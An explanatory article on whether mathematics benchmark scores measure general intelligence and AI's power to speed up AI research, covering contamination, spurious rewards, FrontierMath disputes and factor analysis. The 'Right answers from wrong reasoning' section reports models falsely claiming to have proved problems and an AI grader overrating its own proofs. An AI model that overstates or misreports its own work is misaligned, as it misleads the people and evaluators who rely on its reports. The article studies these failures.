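# Mathematics benchmarks as a measure of general useful intelligence and of AI's power to speed up AI research

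## What do mathematics benchmarks test, and what are they taken to show?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The problems in mathematics benchmarks range from school arithmetic to questions that no mathematician has answered, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

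Mathematics became a popular way to test AI for practical reasons. Skuse explains in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that a solution requires precise step-by-step reasoning, and that a computer can often check the result without subjective judgement or expensive tests.

### From word problems to unsolved problems

The easiest tests still commonly cited are school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 of them. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets (six). Each problem takes two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Only the final number is graded, so a model that reaches it through faulty reasoning still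 gets credit. The problems were hard for AI in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that, with their baseline training method, a model would need about 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of them, some 57,000 times as many as the largest model they tried. Nobody built a model that large, but GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023. GSM8K had become saturated, meaning that leading systems scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

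*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics contests. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must count the different pairs he can choose (seven). The model writes its answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the stored answer, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. When the dataset was released, large language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who did not like mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. By 2024, according to Skuse, OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%.

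The hardest problems in MATH come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. AI developers also test models on each year's new AIME. The first problem in 2025 was to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97" (the answer is 70). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that publicly available models of 2025 solved more than 95% of competition problems up to difficulty 5, on a scale that put that year's Olympiad problems between 7 and 9.

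Unlike these tests, the Olympiad itself requires contestants to write proofs. Each country sends six pre-university students, who face six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). In a famous problem from 1988, contestants had to prove that if *a* and *b* are positive integers and *ab* + 1 divides *a*² + *b*², the quotient is a perfect square. Judges award up to seven points per problem. In 2025 the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students', according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Google's systems solved four of the six problems in 2024, after people had translated the questions into formal notation by hand. In 2025 Google and OpenAI models solved five, working in ordinary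 language and within the time limit. In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, and seven of the 666 human contestants also achieved perfect scores.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented hundreds of new problems that were meant to be well beyond the models of the time. Epoch AI developed them with more than 60 mathematicians and kept them unpublished to guard against contamination (the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data). The task in one sample problem is to find a prime number *p* for which a sequence of integers, generated by a given rule, is continuous in the *p*-adic sense, where two integers count as close when a high power of *p* divides their difference. The model may run code as it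 works. It then submits a short program, and a script checks whether the program's output matches the known answer. Because the answers are large numbers or complicated objects, a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models, and all scored below 2%.

Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath problems into four tiers. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates can take experts weeks. In July 2025 the best model on Tier 4 was OpenAI's o4-mini with 6.3%, according to Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath problems,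 so earlier and later scores come from somewhat different sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, and scores models on the rest, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. Later that month GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

The last kind of test uses problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a collection that Epoch AI began in January 2026. Professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems, but a program can check a proposed solution. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, where any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed grid in moments, but nobody had found one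 that worked. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, so the collection records which problems have been solved and by whom, and doesn't give a percentage score for ranking models.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a companion benchmark that does yield a percentage. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose its 68 unsolved problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős posed or studied. One is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The model has $300 and 72 hours for each problem, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four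 other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, Astra solved five.

Within one month, Astra scored 97.6% on one test of research-level mathematics and 3% on another. Some of that gap comes from the requirement to write proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the rest comes from the second test's use of problems that nobody had solved. Either figure alone would mislead a reader about how good Astra is at mathematics. The lower score was also soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

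### How a model learns mathematics

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of parameters. Its training begins with text from much of the internet, cut into short pieces called tokens. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model grammar, facts, styles of writing and some arithmetic. It teaches less mathematics than one might expect because, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out, mathematics is only a small fraction of online text.

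Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to imitate worked answers. It still uses next-token prediction, but on a much narrower set of text. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 7,500 word problems, each with a solution that a person had written out in sentences. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it had learned to write out its working, and 5.2% when it had learned to give the answer alone. The method is limited by the solutions it trains on, because somebody has to produce them and the model learns to resemble them.

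In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model trains without worked solutions. It tries each problem, often many times, and an automatic check compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the sequences of steps that led to right answers more likely and the others less likely. Because the model isn't given a method to follow, it can find methods that appear in no textbook, and it can practise on any problem with a known answer. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes the resulting systems, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, as markedly better at mathematics, scientific reasoning and coding.

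Mathematics is unusually well suited to this method because there are many problems at every level of difficulty, with definite answers that take very little effort to check. Lean allows proofs to be checked automatically too. By contrast, when a model learns to advise a company on whether to open a branch in Lyon, the result arrives years later, depends on much besides the advice, and cannot be replayed a thousand times. The article on reasoning models therefore predicted AI that would be "narrowly superhuman" at abstract tasks with easily verified answers. Because the properties that make mathematics easy to grade in a test also make it easy to train for, a model could become much better at mathematics than at other tasks.

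### Two claims about the scores

People draw two conclusions from high scores. One is that the scores measure general useful intelligence, meaning the ability to do work that people value across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues offered MATH as a test of problem-solving ability, which they defined as analysing a problem, choosing good heuristics from a large set and chaining them together. Nothing in that definition is specific to mathematics. Similarly, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes the most impressive part of OpenAI's Olympiad result as the company's statement that it had used only general-purpose techniques, with no model built for the contest.

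OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra calls it the world's most intelligent model and reports its FrontierMath result in the same opening passage. The announcement's tables show Astra beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, by 97.6% to 87.8%. But Astra lost to Fable by 61.2 to 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic subjects. These two losses don't refute OpenAI's claim, but they do show that the model with the best mathematics score need not lead on other tests.

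The other conclusion is that mathematics scores indicate how much AI can speed up AI research. AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI progress is faster than it would be without AI's help; a factor of two would fit two years of progress into one. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a broad version of the argument in remarks that appear in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). He said that many aspects of science are engineering plus mathematics, and that models could within a year be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields. Brown was talking about science in general, so applying his argument to AI research requires a further step. Epoch AI suggested one when it launched its collection of unsolved problems. A system that solves problems which have resisted serious human effort might be acquiring research taste, the ability to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing,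 and that taste might carry over to other fields. Epoch AI also left open the possibility that mathematics, like chess and Go, is unusually easy for AI because it is so formal.

### A proxy and its target

In both claims the score serves as a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and that people use in place of one that is hard to measure. Whether a proxy is any good depends on how it is related to its target. It may correlate with the target, so that the two tend to be high or low together. It may help to cause the target. Or the proxy and the target may share a cause, with neither acting on the other. Causation and a shared cause both produce correlation, which is why a correlation cannot by itself reveal what lies behind it. (A score, strictly speaking, causes nothing. What might cause something is the ability behind it.)

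Suppose a teacher wants to know how well the children in a new class understand what they read. A thorough assessment would take weeks, so the teacher gives them a ten-minute vocabulary test. The test sorts the class by understanding quite well, because children who read a lot both pick up words and get practice in following a story or an argument. If the teacher then tries to improve their understanding by drilling them on the fifty words in the test, scores will rise sharply, but understanding will barely improve, apart from a little on passages that happen to contain those words. And if the school begins to rank its teachers by the results, every class will drill the list, and the test will no longer show which children understand what they read.

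Mathematics scores can indicate general intelligence even if mathematical ability contributes nothing to other abilities, as long as they share a cause. For example, if larger models with more training are better at everything, the generally capable models will also score well in mathematics. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) observes that scores on very different benchmarks rise together and offers two possible explanations. Companies may work on every domain before each release, for instance by obtaining training data for each, or models may have some underlying general capability, akin to IQ in people. Either would make mathematics scores a fair predictor of performance in other domains for the models that companies build now. Under the first explanation, however, a company that put all its effort into mathematics would get a model that was better at mathematics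 and little else.

The claim that mathematics benchmarks measure AI's power to speed up AI research has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that models that do well at mathematics also tend to be good at research, which requires only a correlation. The strong reading is that mathematical ability itself makes research go faster, so a laboratory that improved only its model's mathematics would still see its research speed up. Evidence for the weak reading is not enough to establish the strong one.

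Selecting hard for high scores on a proxy can make it a less reliable measure, and Cobbe and colleagues observed this in mathematics. They had one model write many solutions to each word problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. They then kept the solution that the verifier rated highest. The share of correct answers rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400 per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the wider search finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. AI companies now select hard for high benchmark scores, a practice known in the field as "benchmaxxing".

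## Can a mathematics score rise without mathematical ability rising?

Researchers have shown several ways a mathematics score can rise without mathematical ability rising. A model may remember the test problems, depend on their usual wording, reach right answers by bad reasoning, or learn to write its answers in the form the grader expects. These effects were large in some models from 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2026 they no longer cast doubt on whether the best models can do mathematics, but they still make it hard to tell which of two good models is better.

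### Problems the model has seen before

Published test problems get copied around the internet, so they easily end up in training data. To find out how much this had inflated scores on GSM8K, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, produced a new set of similar problems called GSM1k. People wrote its 1,205 problems without AI help. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the model must work out the price per share at which he would make a $24 profit, which is $44. The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers had people try both. They solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Other people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five and were right 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

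Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, and the models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation. But memorisation accounted for only a small part of the scores. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, which it could not have seen. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

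Some newer tests avoid contamination by regularly replacing their questions. MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers in Zurich and Sofia, draws questions from recent mathematics papers every month and retires them after three months. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model almost always scores about the same on sets published before its release as on sets published after it. If contamination were raising scores much, models would do better on the older sets.

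### New numbers and irrelevant details

A model might also have learned the pattern of a problem without understanding it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with different names and numbers, keeping the method of solution the same. The score of Google's small Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%.

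Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object that many of the drops could be due to chance. A score based on 100 questions is uncertain by several points, and the original analysis treated it as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their analysis but accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

Chance cannot explain the other main result of GSM-Symbolic, that models' scores fell when each problem included a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. The score of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. GPT-4o scored 63.1%, and o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, still scored 77.4%.

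GPT-4o solved nearly all the problems with new numbers, where a remembered answer would have been wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore went further than the evidence when they concluded that language models were matching patterns from their training data and could not reason logically. The results do show that the models had learned to use every fact in a word problem in their calculations. That habit works well on school tests but badly in most jobs, where much of the available information is irrelevant.

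### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs, and had four judges with olympiad experience mark the proofs. Leading models were by then matching top students on the AIME, a qualifying contest for the USAMO that requires only numerical answers. But seven of the 11 models scored below 5% on the USAMO, and the best, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42.

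The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it held in general. Some of the mistakes seemed to come from training that rewards a single final answer. For example, on a problem whose correct answer was all even positive integers, Alibaba's QwQ worked this out but then wrote "2" in the answer box.

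A year later, on the 2026 USAMO, MathArena gave GPT-5.4 a score of 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. Three AI models marked the proofs, which is a reason for some caution. When Petrov and colleagues tried AI marking in 2025, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges gave them 0.9. But human judges did give AI proofs gold-medal marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

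False claims of success have become rarer as well, at least in the best models. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test prompts models to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses to the August 2026 problems. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and stated in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it.

### Rewards at random

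In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded only wrong ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them.

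There are several explanations, and more than one may be right. Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the model's habit of reasoning by writing computer code, although it could not run the code. The model got 60.9% of its answers right when it wrote code, compared with 28.0% when it did not. The training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that tends to strengthen whatever a model already does often. After training with meaningless rewards, the model wrote code in over 90% of its answers, up from 65%.

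*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the Qwen model had memorised much of the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On problems published after the Qwen model, its rate fell to zero. When Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

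The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with those in Alibaba's own reports and in standardised tests. Most of the papers had measured the models badly before training, for instance with unsuitable prompts or answer formats. Some models scored lower after training than they should have scored before it.

If the model was recalling answers, its higher score overstated its ability, but if it had been failing to show what it could do, its lower score understated it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence that the second case occurs. An early version of OLMo-2, another small open model, was trained with coin-toss rewards on strings of random text, preceded by an instruction to solve the mathematics problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training contained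 no mathematics to learn, so most of that ability must have been there already.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research, describes the cause as unresolved. It reports that researchers agree that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the Qwen model, meaningless rewards changed the model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

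### The disputes over FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are secret, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time that OpenAI announced a record score of about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch AI kept some problems back for independent testing and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the benchmark. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company that can measure its progress on a test while building a model has an advantage over its rivals, even if it never trains on the questions.

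Another dispute followed in early 2025, when OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath but Epoch AI's own test found 11%. In OpenAI's run, the model had a Python tool and far more time to reason. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, read the records of that run and found that the model used the extra time to catch many of its own errors. Both figures may have been accurate, but the public could use the model only as Epoch AI had tested it.

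The high score also seemed inconsistent with o3-mini's other results. OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 28% of the problems in what was then the hardest tier, almost as large a share as in the whole set. Yet the same model earned 0.9 points out of 42 on the USAMO. Critics argued that the tiers didn't reflect how hard the problems were for AI. A problem may count as research-level because the necessary background takes years to acquire, but a language model already has that background. The remaining work may be a routine calculation, or a pattern that the model can guess without proving it. However, in Epoch AI's test, o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the others, which complicates this argument.

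Secrecy made such disagreements hard to settle, since outsiders could inspect only a few sample problems. Even those got little scrutiny, and one contained a meaningless formula for about four months before anyone told its author. In June 2026, 42% of the problems were corrected or removed, which suggests that there were many other faults. These probably lowered scores more often than they raised them, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Some of the remaining problems may have been faulty rather than difficult.

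Even so, FrontierMath ranks models much as other tests do. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement) between 28 models' scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and on ArXivMath, MathArena's set of questions from new papers. The scores would not match so closely if those on FrontierMath had come mainly from leaked problems.

### What the 2025 olympiad medals showed

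When Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result revealed little about progress because the choice of problems was unlucky. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, a rating only two other olympiad problems had received since 2000.

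AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for formal proofs, had solved one rated 40 the year before. The medal therefore placed the new models somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", a range that already included the older systems.

Before the contest, Epoch AI had also warned that medals are a poor measure of AI. The score needed for gold depends on how the human contestants do, and people and models find different things hard. In the 2025 contest, for example, the problem that people found easiest becomes simple once one notices that a line must run along the side of a triangle. The models proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra.

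The results did show that the models had become more reliable. Each company submitted one solution per problem, and five of its six solutions were complete proofs. A few months earlier, publicly available models had been presenting invalid proofs as valid. This kind of reliability also matters outside mathematics, because no program can check most professional work, just as none can check a proof written in ordinary language.

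According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the olympiad's president said the olympiad could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal, he was unable to help the research mathematicians there.

### Problems that nobody had solved

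The strongest reply to these doubts is to test AI on problems whose solutions are not in its training data. First Proof is a set of research problems that mathematicians had not made public before the test. In its second round, in June 2026, the best model got 6 out of 10 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, paid experts spent two days marking the proofs and accepted those whose flaws were minor and easy to repair. The models were especially good at finding obscure results in the literature and persistently trying known techniques. One succeeded with a method that the mathematicians who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

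Epoch AI's collections of open problems go further, because nobody had a solution that could leak. A problem may occasionally be listed as open when somebody solved it in a forgotten paper. That cannot explain the famous problems that fell to AI in the second half of 2026:

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*
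- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** In October OpenAI released a proof of this conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can even slightly beat the standard approximations, unless a vast class of hard problems turns out to be easy. Scott Aaronson describes it in *The Mathocalypse*.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This conjecture, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with the help of AI in November.
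- **The polynomial Hirsch conjecture.** Sophie Huiberts describes OpenAI's November disproof in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication on the same day.
- **The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** In December an OpenAI model disproved it by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar.

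Leakage is disputed for one of these proofs. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is about who deserves credit for that proof and does not affect the others. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games conjecture for years, said that the proof of it introduces a completely new construction. The mathematical ability is real, because remembered answers, familiar wording and lenient marking cannot produce results like these, several of which a computer has checked in Lean.

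### Comparing one model with another

Famous proofs are less helpful for ranking models. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and no rival is known to have had the same resources for that problem. Companies also announce successes more readily than failures. Benchmarks give every model the same problems, but the best models' scores are now so close that small differences decide the order. Astra's ten-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 amounts to only four problems.

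The order also depends on which mathematical skill a benchmark tests. Dekoninck and colleagues give these scores for MathArena's latest sets:

| Model | Final answers (ArXivMath, October) | Response to false claims (BrokenArXiv, October) | Formal proofs (ArXivLean, September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
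| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

Gemini beats Opus at finding answers, but it scores only 39.8% on BrokenArXiv, where a model that responded to every false claim by saying it had no proof would score 66.7%. For someone who wants a proof they can trust, the BrokenArXiv score matters more than the answer-finding score. Opus leads only on formal proofs, perhaps because writing them in Lean resembles programming, which it is good at.

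Developers can also improve a score by training on similar problems, without seeing the test. Dekoninck and colleagues used their question-writing method to produce almost 6,000 training questions from older papers. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on worked answers to these questions raised its score by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. The gain may come partly from real mathematical skill and partly from familiarity with the style of question, and readers cannot tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

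A difference of a few points between two current models is therefore weak evidence that one is better at mathematics. Differences between generations of models are much larger. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would score 17.6% on MathArena's current problems, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

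## Are models that are good at mathematics good at everything else?

Over the history of language models, those with higher mathematics scores have usually scored higher on other tests too. Much of this is because newer and larger models are better at almost everything. When researchers control for a model's age, the link weakens but does not disappear. It is least reliable among leading models released in the same month.

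### Mental tests in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in mathematics also tended to do well in classics and French, and even at telling musical notes apart. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, contributes to every mental task. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that people's scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively, and that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in a set of tests. The same factor predicts how people do in education and at work, so an employer can learn something about an applicant from a mathematics test even if the job involves no mathematics.

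Psychologists still disagree about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman thought that *g*, or general ability, was something real in the mind, a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities. Any two tests would share some of them, so their scores would correlate even if no general ability existed. In a more recent theory, abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook.

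Whatever the cause in people, the same inference may fail for machines. Krakauer points out that models are not separate individuals as people are. Companies build each model to improve on the last, train them on much the same internet text, and know which benchmarks the public will look at. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Models also differ enormously in their number of parameters, which affects almost every score and has no equivalent in people.

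Tests for people and benchmarks for AI are also designed differently. According to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025), designers of tests for people start by defining the ability they want to measure, then try to rule out other reasons for a good result. Benchmark makers more often collect a very large number of questions that seem to require the ability. The designers of a history exam would be expected to find out if it rewarded neat handwriting, but a similar fault in a benchmark might go unnoticed for years.

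### How to look for a general factor

Two statistical methods dominate this research. Both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If scores on all the benchmarks rise and fall together, this sum captures most of the differences between models, and its value for one model is enough to estimate all of that model's scores fairly well. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variation. For ten benchmarks, that is 10% if they are unrelated, 73% if they correlate at 0.7, and 100% if they correlate perfectly.

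Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the scores come from. In its simplest version, a model's score on a benchmark is

*x* = *λf* + *e*

where *f* is the model's level on the general factor, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and *e* is everything peculiar to the benchmark, such as a special skill or a confusing instruction. If the scores and the factor are on a standard scale, *λ*² is the share of the benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for. Multiplying the loadings of two benchmarks gives the correlation that the hypothesis predicts between them. Principal component analysis has no separate place for *e*, so a quirk of one benchmark can end up in a component that looks like a general ability.

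Neither method can show that a model contains a general ability. A general capability factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. It may summarise many abilities without causing any of them, just as a consumer price index summarises prices that tend to rise together but does not cause them to rise.

### One factor or several

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two randomly chosen models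 on one benchmark is also better on the other about 75% of the time, and 0.79 means about 80%. A mathematics benchmark therefore predicts how models rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as on another mathematics benchmark.

Factor analysis gives a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The mathematics contest AIME 2025 had a loading of 0.870 on this factor, which therefore accounts for about 76% of the variation in AIME scores. τ-Bench, which tests models on simulated customer service, had a loading of 0.818. Multiplying the two loadings gives a predicted correlation of 0.71 between contest mathematics and customer service, which have little obvious in common.

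AIME, however, had only the fifth-highest loading of the ten. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest, at 0.943. Science questions would therefore have been a better single predictor of a model's general level than contest mathematics.

Other researchers have found more than one factor. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising news, answering medical questions and judging ethical situations, and found eight factors. Mathematics fell under "precision and fidelity", along with a task about whether summaries were faithful to a text. The studies disagree partly because they used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors larger than those that random data would produce. Maimon and colleagues aimed to cover 85% of the variation,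 and by that standard the single factor that covered 75% would not have been enough.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Krakauer's first component accounted for 90% of the variation across just five benchmarks, all of which asked models to answer questions or write short pieces of text or code. The first component accounted for only about half of the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a wider collection that included watching videos, operating a computer and playing games. The two analyses also used different models and methods, but the comparison suggests that the general factor looks larger when the tests are more alike, and useful work is more varied than any of these collections.

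### How Epoch AI puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the general factor into a score for each model. It has to solve a practical problem, which is that few models have taken the same tests. GPT-2 would score nothing on FrontierMath, and nobody bothers to give a model of 2026 the tests of 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

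score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), with *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*<sub>*b*</sub> is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. A fourth unit adds only three more points, which is why we can learn little about models from a saturated benchmark.

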